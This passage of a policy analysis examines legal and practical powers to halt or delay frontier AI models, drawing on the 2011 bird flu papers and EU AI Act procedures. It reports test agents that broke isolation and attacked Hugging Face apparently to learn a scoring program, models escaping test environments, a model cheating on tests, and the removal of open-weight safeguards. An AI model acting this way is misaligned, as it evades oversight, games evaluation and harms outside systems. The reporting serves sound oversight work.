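Officials also can't use a lawful power to punish a critic. Judge Lin found that the administration had done this to Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, and the digital rights group EFF had made the same argument in a brief. This objection applies whether or not a model is speech, because the protected speech is the company's public statements. A developer would look for evidence of retaliation, such as Defense Secretary Hegseth's reaction to the June export order. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth celebrated the order by writing that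 "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

### Does the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. A developer that had spent billions of dollars on a model would ask for compensation, but would probably lose unless the government took the model for its own use.

Courts treat taking over a business differently from ordering it to stop. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had to pay for a coal mine's losses after seizing the mine to avert a strike. During the Second World War, officials ordered gold mines to close so that the miners and equipment could go to more useful work. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines.

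When a regulation only reduces the value of property, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the kind of action the government took. A developer whose own safety policy says it may withhold a dangerous model can hardly claim that a delay was unforeseeable. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court also warned that people who make goods for sale should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless.

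The developer's case would be strongest if the government permanently banned a harmless model. Even then, the developer would normally get money rather than an order letting it release the model, so this argument is little use to a company that wants to launch next week. It might deter officials, who would have to explain the payment to Congress.

### A ban on publishing weights

Suppose officials learn that an American developer is about to post the weights of a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen, and they order it not to. If no statute authorizes the order, the developer's best objection is that the president has no power to issue it. The government could call the order an export control, but export rules leave people largely free to publish. The government's best reply would be that nobody can recall the weights once they are posted, so waiting for Congress could make any later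 law useless. That is a good reason for Congress to act quickly, but the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills despite his argument that the country urgently needed steel.

If Congress had passed a statute, the main objection would be that the ban violates free speech. The government would say that the ban targets what the weights do, and that the developer can still publish its research and source code or offer a hosted model. The government would probably win under intermediate scrutiny. It could also win under strict scrutiny if its tests of the model were convincing, but it would probably lose if a court required proof of near-certain harm, as in the Pentagon Papers case.

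An order to halt a release would be harder to defend if a Chinese company had already published equally dangerous weights, because the judge would ask what the order achieved. In *The Progressive*, the government dropped its case once similar information was in print.

### A 60-day delay of a hosted model

A developer has a weaker free-speech claim when it only wants to sell access to a model. Without a statute, though, a short delay has the same basic defect as a ban, because a president who lacks the power to block a release also lacks the power to delay it for 60 days. The Supreme Court ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills after 55 days, which is very fast for a case that reaches the Court. A 60-day order could easily expire before the justices ruled, so the developer would need a trial judge to suspend it in the first week or two.

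If a statute authorized the order, the developer's best objection would be procedural. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down a Chicago film-licensing scheme that let officials take 50 to 57 days before the matter reached a judge. If courts treated a hosted model like a film, the American AI Security Act's 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days, could fail for the same reason unless the developer could get before a judge sooner.

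The government would reply that it is testing a product for dangerous abilities, not reviewing speech for offensive content. This seems right, and officials who gave reasons and offered a hearing in the first few days would probably win. A claim for compensation would almost certainly fail. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking.

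### A stronger filter on biological questions

An order to block more biological questions would burden a developer much less than a ban, but it raises a harder free-speech question because it singles out a subject. Users could object that they have a right to learn about biology. Such an order might also block a lot of harmless speech, since Fable 5's original filters reacted even to "What is protein?"

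The government would answer that it only wants to block practical help with weapons. Even Paradis accepts some laws of this kind, and the Lawfare article notes that courts have long allowed limits on speech that is part of a crime. But the federal law on teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction applies only if the teacher intends a crime or knows that one is planned, and a developer usually doesn't know what its users plan. The government would have to persuade a court that a model which answers millions of strangers needs a different rule.

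Without a statute, an order to add the filter would fail for the same reason as the other two, because officials can't compel a company to redesign a product on the president's order alone. A statute would probably be upheld if it defined the forbidden help narrowly, for example as steps for making a listed pathogen more transmissible. A statute that covered "dangerous biological information" would be open to challenge as vague, because neither the developer nor a biology student could tell what it meant.

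Requiring a filter could also amount to a ban if nobody knows how to build one that meets the standard. The Lawfare article argues that the government may constitutionally keep a model off the market until safety research catches up. It would object if officials deliberately set an impossible standard, though a developer would find that intent hard to prove.

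## What does the 2011 delay of the bird flu papers show?

The bird flu case shows that a government can delay the release of dangerous information for several months just by asking, but may then have to allow full publication if nobody has found a safe way to share it. In 2011, two research teams made a lethal flu virus spread through the air between mammals, and the US government asked them to leave key details out of their papers. The teams waited, but by the end of June 2012 journals had published both papers with their methods and data.

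### Two papers and a request

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and doesn't pass easily between them. By early 2012, about 600 human cases had been recorded, and about 60% of those patients had died, according to figures an MP gave in a Dutch House of Representatives debate (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een algemeen overleg*, 2012). The true death rate may be lower, because mild cases often go unrecorded.

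Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Scientists had doubted that H5N1 could spread this way among mammals, so the results were a useful warning that it might cause a pandemic, but the details might also help somebody start one. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

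The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. In autumn 2011 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. The board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and passed the advice on to the authors and editors as "non-binding recommendations", according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (20 December 2011).

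The editors would consider shortened papers only if flu researchers and health officials could still get the full details, according to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). On 20 January 2012 leading flu researchers, 36 by the board's count, announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments of this kind. They later extended the halt, which lasted until January 2013. The Dutch government believed the researchers had also promised not to publish during the first 60 days.

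In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought experts together to discuss the two studies. They concluded that the findings mattered a great deal for public health and preferred a longer delay to publishing censored papers. A Dutch MP, Karen Gerbrands, complained that the panel had too many virologists, including the head of Fouchier's own research group, and hardly any security experts.

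### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further changes, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

New information had changed some minds. One author had clarified that the mutated virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' noses or windpipes, not when the ferrets caught it through the air. The majority concluded that neither paper explained how to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. They also thought the details could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

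The six dissenters thought Fouchier's modified virus was probably as harmful as the natural strain, and that his paper could directly help somebody misuse it. They also doubted the benefit to health officials, because existing monitoring was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread. Michael Osterholm, a flu expert on the board, complained in a letter that the meeting had been "one-sided". According to CTV News, he pointed out that the board had heard how the details would help monitoring but had received no briefing on how well the monitoring worked. This criticism is serious because much of the case for publication depended on the benefit to monitoring. But the board also heard a classified briefing from national security officials.

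NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, 185 days after NIH announced its request.

### Why nobody could share the details selectively

The first recommendation depended on finding a way to give the full details only to people who needed them. When the board reconvened in March, officials told it that they were still looking for one. In November the board wrote that the only choices were still to publish openly or to restrict the information severely, for example by classifying it.

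One difficulty was that many people had a good reason to see the details, including vaccine researchers and health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating in birds. Somebody would have had to vet them, and each person approved would have made a leak more likely. Classifying the papers would have kept out most of the foreigners among them.

The US also depended on those countries for information about new strains. The board worried that the US would seem to be hiding useful health findings from its partners. The Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that countries might stop sharing virus samples if they thought they got too little in return.

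The board said many of the other obstacles were legal ones. American export rules, for instance, generally exempt research that scientists are free to publish, so agreeing to withhold the details could have meant that researchers needed a licence to send them to a colleague abroad.

The Dutch government did manage selective sharing once. It let Fouchier's team reveal the details at the WHO meeting to 19 people whose names and positions the government knew. A Dutch official supervised, and the team had to take back any information it handed out. This worked for a short discussion, but a laboratory that checks virus samples every week would need to keep the details.

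### The pressure on the researchers

The American government relied on the board's advice, NIH's position as funder, and the researchers' and editors' concern for their reputations to delay the papers. No American official ordered anyone to wait. The government never asked for a court order against the journals, and such an order would have had to overcome the strong presumption against prior restraint.

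It is hard to tell which of these mattered most. Both teams had good reason to keep NIH happy, because they would want more grants. But NIH did not fund *Science* or *Nature*, and their editors held the papers back too. The editors probably took the danger seriously, and they would have looked reckless if they had ignored the board's first warning of this kind.

### The Dutch licence

The Netherlands went further and told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish. The European Union's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, includes H5N1 and technology for modifying it. Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible for foreign trade, told parliament on 8 March 2012 that sending the paper to an American journal was therefore an export. Officials saw the licence requirement as their only legal tool, according to van der Bruggen's *Gain-of-Function Debate*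 (2015).

Bleker thought a paper in a Dutch journal would need a licence too, because people outside Europe would read it. Henk Jan Ormel, an MP, replied that by that logic a scientist would need one to publish in the *Barneveldse Krant*, a local newspaper. Ormel also asked whether Fouchier had broken the law by describing his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Bleker said that Fouchier might have, but that he himself couldn't judge. Ormel pointed out that viruses built from scratch would not be on the list, however dangerous they were.

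Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April. The government had taken the American decision into account, and Fouchier said a refusal after that would have been "strange", according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

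The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that scientists don't need export licences for their papers. It lost in September 2013. In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because Erasmus had already received its licence and so had nothing to complain about. No ruling now in force settles whether publishing a paper is an export, or whether Fouchier's work counted as basic research, which European rules exempt. In an interview with Arms Control Law, van der Bruggen said the common view was that researchers still needed a licence, and that anyone who objected should sue before applying for one. The lawsuit over the Fable 5 order also ended without a ruling on the main question.

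### The policies that followed

The US government published its first policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting. The policy required federal agencies to look for dangerous experiments in the work they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. The board had long argued for finding such risks early in a project, when scientists can still choose a safer way to answer the same question. If an agency couldn't reduce the risk enough, it could ask for voluntary cuts to a paper, classify the research or stop paying for it. Officials already had these options in 2011, but agencies would now consider them sooner.

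In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The immediate cause was a series of accidents at federal laboratories that summer. One laboratory had shipped live anthrax by mistake, and staff at another had found forgotten samples of smallpox. By then the debate had moved from terrorism to the risk of a laboratory leak, so the bird flu papers were probably only part of the reason for the pause.

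NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. A panel weighs the likely benefits against the risks and asks whether a safer experiment would work instead. By early 2019 it had approved new work in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories.

President Trump replaced this approach with a stricter one in May 2025. His executive order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities) in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also paused funding for such work elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

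All four measures work mainly through federal funding, so they largely don't cover privately funded laboratories, although separate laws control who may possess the most dangerous pathogens. To address this gap, the 2025 order called for a strategy on research without federal money, and for draft legislation wherever the government lacked the authority to carry out that strategy.

### Did the delay do any good?

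The delay gave the board time to discover that it had partly misunderstood the results, the authors time to clarify their papers, and other experts time to comment. Waiting made sense even though the papers were eventually published, because a delay can end at any time but publication can't be undone. The delay also meant that health officials got the details a few months late, which would have mattered much more if H5N1 had begun to spread between people that spring.

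But the board originally wanted to keep the details from people who might misuse them, and the delay did that for only about six months. Even during those months the secrecy was incomplete, because Fouchier had already told a conference that the experiment worked. He also argued that a terrorist would have much easier options than modifying H5N1, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. If he was right, the secrecy protected people from a fairly small risk.

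The second vote is also weaker evidence of good deliberation than it looks. Both the majority and the dissenters said a way to share sensitive findings with selected people was critically needed. If one had existed in March 2012, some of the twelve might have preferred it to full publication. But their stated reasons were mostly about the papers' contents, so the lack of a sharing system probably didn't decide the vote by itself.

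Nobody knows what would have happened if the board had voted the other way. The editors had agreed to consider shortened papers only if there was a way to share the removed details, and no such system existed. They could have published anyway, and the US government would have had little means of stopping them other than its funding. The Dutch government could have refused the licence, and a court would then have had to decide whether the refusal was legal.

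### How a frontier model differs

| | Bird flu papers | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | NIH funded both teams | Mostly private investors and customers |
| Who holds the dangerous part before release | Two teams, and the people who read their manuscripts | Usually one developer, for each model |
| Release in stages | Nobody found a workable way | Possible with a hosted model, but not once the weights are public |
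| Cost of waiting | Scientific credit and slower research | Revenue, and perhaps a lead over competitors |
| Whether others can rebuild it | A skilled flu laboratory probably could | Rival developers probably can, often within months |

Funding gives a government much less leverage over AI developers. In 2011 one agency funded both teams known to have the results, so a single request reached them both. Anthropic earns very little from government contracts, and Chinese developers don't depend on American money. A developer also loses more by waiting. Fouchier and Kawaoka could still expect full credit for their discoveries after a six-month delay, but an AI model may be out of date by then.

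The government has a big advantage with a hosted model, because the developer can let people use it and later withdraw their access. The organisations in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview without holding its weights, and Anthropic could cut off any that misused it. The board couldn't do this with the bird flu methods, because a scientist who has read a method can't be made to forget it. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this advantage and is in roughly the same position as *Science* was after publishing its bird flu paper in June 2012.

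Withholding something also works only until others can make it themselves. Two teams had made H5N1 airborne at about the same time, and the board noted that both had used well-known techniques. Once other virologists knew it was possible, they had a good reason to try. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but those that can are already trying to match one another, so secrecy about one model probably delays the others by months at most.

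A delay of months helps less against a pathogen than against a software flaw. The six-month delay did little to protect anyone against H5N1, because it didn't lead to a new vaccine. In its November report, the board suggested that it might be right to withhold some findings until countermeasures were widely available, which could take years. A model that helps people make pathogens raises the same problem, and its developer is even less likely to wait that long.

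Officials could copy the board's procedure without new power over developers if developers gave reviewers access. The board read the full manuscripts, questioned the authors and published its vote with the reasons on both sides. By contrast, the public knows CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic. An independent panel could meet for two days within a period like the 27 days before Astra's release. But the bird flu board's first review took about two months, so an AI panel would need its members, security clearances and test methods in place before the notice arrived.

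## What can an order to stop a model reach, and how much time does it buy?

A stop order works only if it goes to somebody who can switch the model off. For a hosted model, that is the developer, though other companies may also be running copies. Nobody can switch off every copy of a model whose weights are public. Even a complete stop gains limited time, because other developers usually catch up within months.

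| Target | Who has to act | How fast | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer | Hours | Answers that users have saved |
| Copies on other companies' clouds | Each cloud company, or the customer that controls the copy | Hours to days | Any copy that officials don't know about |
| Agents already running | The developer, the business using the agent, and the owners of the systems it has entered | Minutes to cut off the model, longer to clean up | Programs the agent started and tasks it left half done |
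| Model used only inside the developer | The developer | Hours, once somebody notices a problem | The model, and any harm it has already done |
| Published weights | Websites and clouds that offer them | Days | Every downloaded copy |
| Foreign model | The foreign developer or its government | Unknown | Use outside the United States, and any published weights |

The June order tested only the first two rows, so the other speeds are rough estimates.

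### Hosted models and their copies

Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it took Fable 5 offline for everyone within five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. But users who had already obtained working attack code could keep it. The shutdown also affected people who depended on the model. Maldonado writes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that British lawmakers noted that hospitals were using Fable 5 when it went offline.

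Copies outside the developer's control are harder to stop. In June, Amazon's cloud service had to cut off its own customers at Anthropic's request. Anthropic had no way to switch off Claude once the Pentagon had it, so an order to Anthropic alone would have left the Pentagon's copies running.

Officials would also struggle to confirm that a company had deleted a model. Perez gives the example of Everalbum, a photo company that trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent. The Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to delete the model, but relied on the company's sworn statement that it had. An outsider can't easily check such a statement, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them quickly, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

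### Agents that are already running

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. If it depends on a hosted model, the developer can stop it from choosing new steps by cutting off the model. But programs it has already started on other computers may keep running, and somebody has to find them.

A sudden stop can also do harm. Perez describes how firefighters in Quebec in 2013 shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train, as railway instructions directed. This cut off the air supply to the brakes, which were helping to hold the train on a slope. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could likewise leave the hospital with two incomplete sets. Officials who order a stop therefore need to know what the agents are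 doing, but the developer may not know what its customers' agents are doing.

### Harm before release

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows that a ban on releasing a model can come too late. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another during an internal test. According to Perez, the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

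Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Officials could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the attack while it was happening, because nobody had yet connected it to OpenAI.

Neither a ban on deployment nor a 30-day review before release would have prevented the attack, because the agents did the damage during a test. To prevent it, officials would have needed to know about the test in advance and have power over how OpenAI ran it. They could then have required stronger isolation, or made OpenAI wait until it had fixed the weaknesses.

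### Published weights and foreign models

Nobody can recall published weights, and built-in safeguards don't make up for that. CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that people who run such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are. Anthropic found that it could weaken refusals in the next version, GLM-5.3, while keeping most of the model's normal abilities, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

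Maldonado therefore argues that the time to intervene is before publication. With a Chinese model, only the developer or the Chinese government can be sure of intervening in time. In August, Z.ai voluntarily said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access to the model. The Trump administration had obtained a delay of about the same length from OpenAI for GPT-5.6.

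### How often does anybody stop a harmful system?

People seldom stop harmful AI systems of any kind, judging by Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez took 1,400 incidents and dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the rest. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified each case independently. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had set in advance, and decided the hardest cases himself.

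A system was stopped in 241 cases. Most often, in 76 of them, the company withdrew its own product. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and an automatic cutoff inside the system worked in 32 cases.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody had a means of stopping the system but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) was missing. For agentic systems, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. A new legal power would therefore probably help more with an ordinary hosted model than with agents that have spread across several companies' computers.

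These numbers are uncertain. The database covers only reported incidents, so it is unlikely to include a stop that quietly prevented harm. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed five.

The split between legal and technical gaps is weaker still. Perez classed deepfakes and other fabricated media spread through platforms as legal gaps, although he accepts that no technology can reliably screen out such material in advance. Classing them as technical would give a very different total. The agentic cases also mostly involve machines that move. Of the 30 with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The data end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, so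 they provide little evidence about the agents that frontier developers are now building.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The time that stopping a model can gain depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it identified the strongest open-weight model and counted back to the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. The lag was six months under a stricter test, which required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one.

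In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately measured hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

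The true lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests indicate.

Results for GLM-5.3 differ on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier. But an October estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking overall. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular said closed models had begun to show similar progress with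 GPT-5.2, in December 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did much worse. When American and British government testers gave it 41 exploit tasks in July, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

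Four to seven months is still a reasonable working range for the lag in hacking ability. AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, so the lag for help with biological weapons could be quite different.

### What 19 or 30 days are worth

The table compares four months (about 122 days) and seven months (about 213 days) with the June suspension, the preview in Executive Order 14409 and the longest review that the American AI Security Act would allow.

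| Length of the stop | Share of a four-month lag | Share of a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days (June suspension) | 16% | 9% |
| 30 days (preview for the government) | 25% | 14% |
| 60 days (longest review under the bill) | 49% | 28% |

Stopping a model doesn't normally lengthen the lag before a rival publishes equally capable weights. Suppose a developer finishes a model today, and a rival will publish equally capable weights in 122 days whatever officials do. If officials delay the developer's release for 30 days, attackers can't use the model during that time. For the next 92 days, they can use it only with the developer's safeguards in place. After that, they can use the rival's model without safeguards.

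The exception is a rival that learns from the model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai built GLM-5.2 partly this way. If they were right, a 30-day hold might delay such a rival by up to 30 days.

A hold helps defenders much more if they can use the model while it lasts. They then have all 122 days to prepare for the open-weight version, and attackers can't use the model for the first 30. If the order shuts defenders out too, they have only 92 days. The June suspension did this to the defenders who were using Mythos 5.

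### What defenders could do in that time

A well-staffed software company can fix a lot of security bugs in 30 days. Mozilla fixed 423 in Firefox in April, after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to the model and to big improvements in the company's own methods for steering models and filtering out false alarms. A company without such methods would probably spend much of the 30 days developing them.

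Volunteers who maintain open-source software are much slower. Anthropic's public count of known patches for the flaws it had reported rose by 532 between 22 May and 2 November, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate, maintainers would patch about 60 flaws in 19 days or 100 in 30, barely reducing the November backlog of 4,458 reports.

Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers before users have installed the update. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done something similar, for about $1,000 each, with Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. In *a year to fix security*, a software developer who writes as jyn says deploying the fixes is now the hard part. So a government that gets a 30-day delay should probably use some of it to get hospitals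 and power companies to install updates they already have.

### Is a stop pointless if rivals offer the same capability?

Critics of the June order argued that it achieved nothing because attackers could use other models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout. In a British government test, GPT-5.5 had completed the same 32-step network attack as Mythos Preview, though less often, succeeding in one of ten attempts. Maldonado adds that stopping a model may push users towards open-weight models, which no American authority can patch or switch off. She wants officials to show that a capability isn't already available elsewhere before they restrict an American model.

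A temporary delay can still be useful. If defenders fix flaws in the meantime, attackers will find fewer of them when they get an equally capable model. Mozilla's experience supports this, and the company wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

The reply is strongest when the model is well ahead of its rivals, as Mythos Preview was in April. If a rival offers a similar hosted model, a stop may still help a little, because an attacker has to get past the rival's safeguards and risks losing the account. A stop helps much less once equally capable weights are public.

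Neither argument gives much support to the June order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the week after Fable 5 went offline, but on AISI's figures it was months behind the best closed models, so its release alone did not make the suspension pointless. The bigger problems were that other models could apparently give the same help, and that defenders lost access too. Before ordering another stop, officials could ask CAISI to repeat the test that raised concern on the best open-weight models, which might take only a few days. If those models did just as well, the government would probably improve security more by helping maintainers write patches and hospitals install them.

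## What can US states and other governments do?

The European Union can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market and fine the developer if it refuses. Neither Britain nor any American state has a similar power. China and South Korea can order AI services to stop, but they wrote those powers mostly to address other dangers. When a model runs on servers abroad, a government can do more to keep its own residents from using it than to stop foreign attackers from using it against them.

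### The European Union's powers, step by step

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. So when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Commission could only ask for information.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model having "high-impact capabilities", or of knowing that the model will have them. The Act as passed presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has these capabilities. Once notified, the Commission treats the model as posing systemic risk unless the developer can show that it is an exception. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as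 posing systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

This notice can arrive while the developer is still training the model, much earlier than OpenAI's announcement about Astra. But officials mainly learn from it that the model is large and capable, which they could often have guessed. They need the developer's risk assessments, its incident reports or the Commission's further powers to learn that the model can break into a hardened operating system.

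The first of these powers is to request documents and other information. When the Commission makes a request, Article 91 requires it to state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn the developer about the fines for misleading answers.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also evaluate a model if the developer's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 92* lets the Commission demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. The AI Office must first consult a board of EU member states.

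*Article 93* lets the Commission act on this information by telling a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. If the developer offers during that dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. A promise like the one Anthropic made to the Commerce Department in June would then become a duty under a published law.

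Under the article, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". It can withdraw a model "where necessary and appropriate", without meeting that condition. Read literally, the article lets officials take a model off the market with less evidence than they would need to require a smaller change, such as a better filter. EU courts require measures to be proportionate, so they would probably expect the Commission to require the smaller change first unless the danger was urgent.

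The Act calls all of these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum fine under *Article 101* is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear its response before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

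The maximum is far above the $10,000 fine under the Defense Production Act, but it may be too low to deter a company that is growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion in February 2026, so 3% of its 2025 turnover must be less than $420 million. At the rate Reuters reported for the end of July, Anthropic takes in that much in under three days. A developer might find it cheaper to pay one fine than to leave the European market, but it would probably expect more fines to follow, and it would be defying a regulator it has to deal with over every later model.

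### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission says it keeps its formal powers in reserve. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice".

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Companies don't have to answer a simple request under the Act's separate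 rules for AI systems, but Article 91 requires model providers to supply the information the Commission requests.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about models that had escaped from their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how many incidents had affected Europe, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

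So far the Commission has publicly used only its power to ask questions. It had found no breach and imposed no penalty by mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In November three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups also complained that the Act's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

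The second complaint is more serious, because officials who can't check a developer's answers will struggle to show that a model should come off the market, however strong their powers are. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but evaluations also need people who can run them, and the most dangerous tests require rare expertise.

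### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers therefore think it does not apply to the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. A Commission official disagrees, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

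The official's view is sensible policy, but the lawyers have a fair point about the Act's text. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents attacking a live company were plainly operating outside the laboratory. But OpenAI never meant to test them there. Still, a developer that knows a model will be powerful enough must notify the Commission before release, so the Act clearly covers unreleased models to some extent.

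Even if the Commission wins this argument, its power to withdraw a model has no effect before release. Officials could try to require better isolation under the power to reduce risks, but they would have to evaluate the model first. And the test would normally take place outside Europe, on a model that no European had used.

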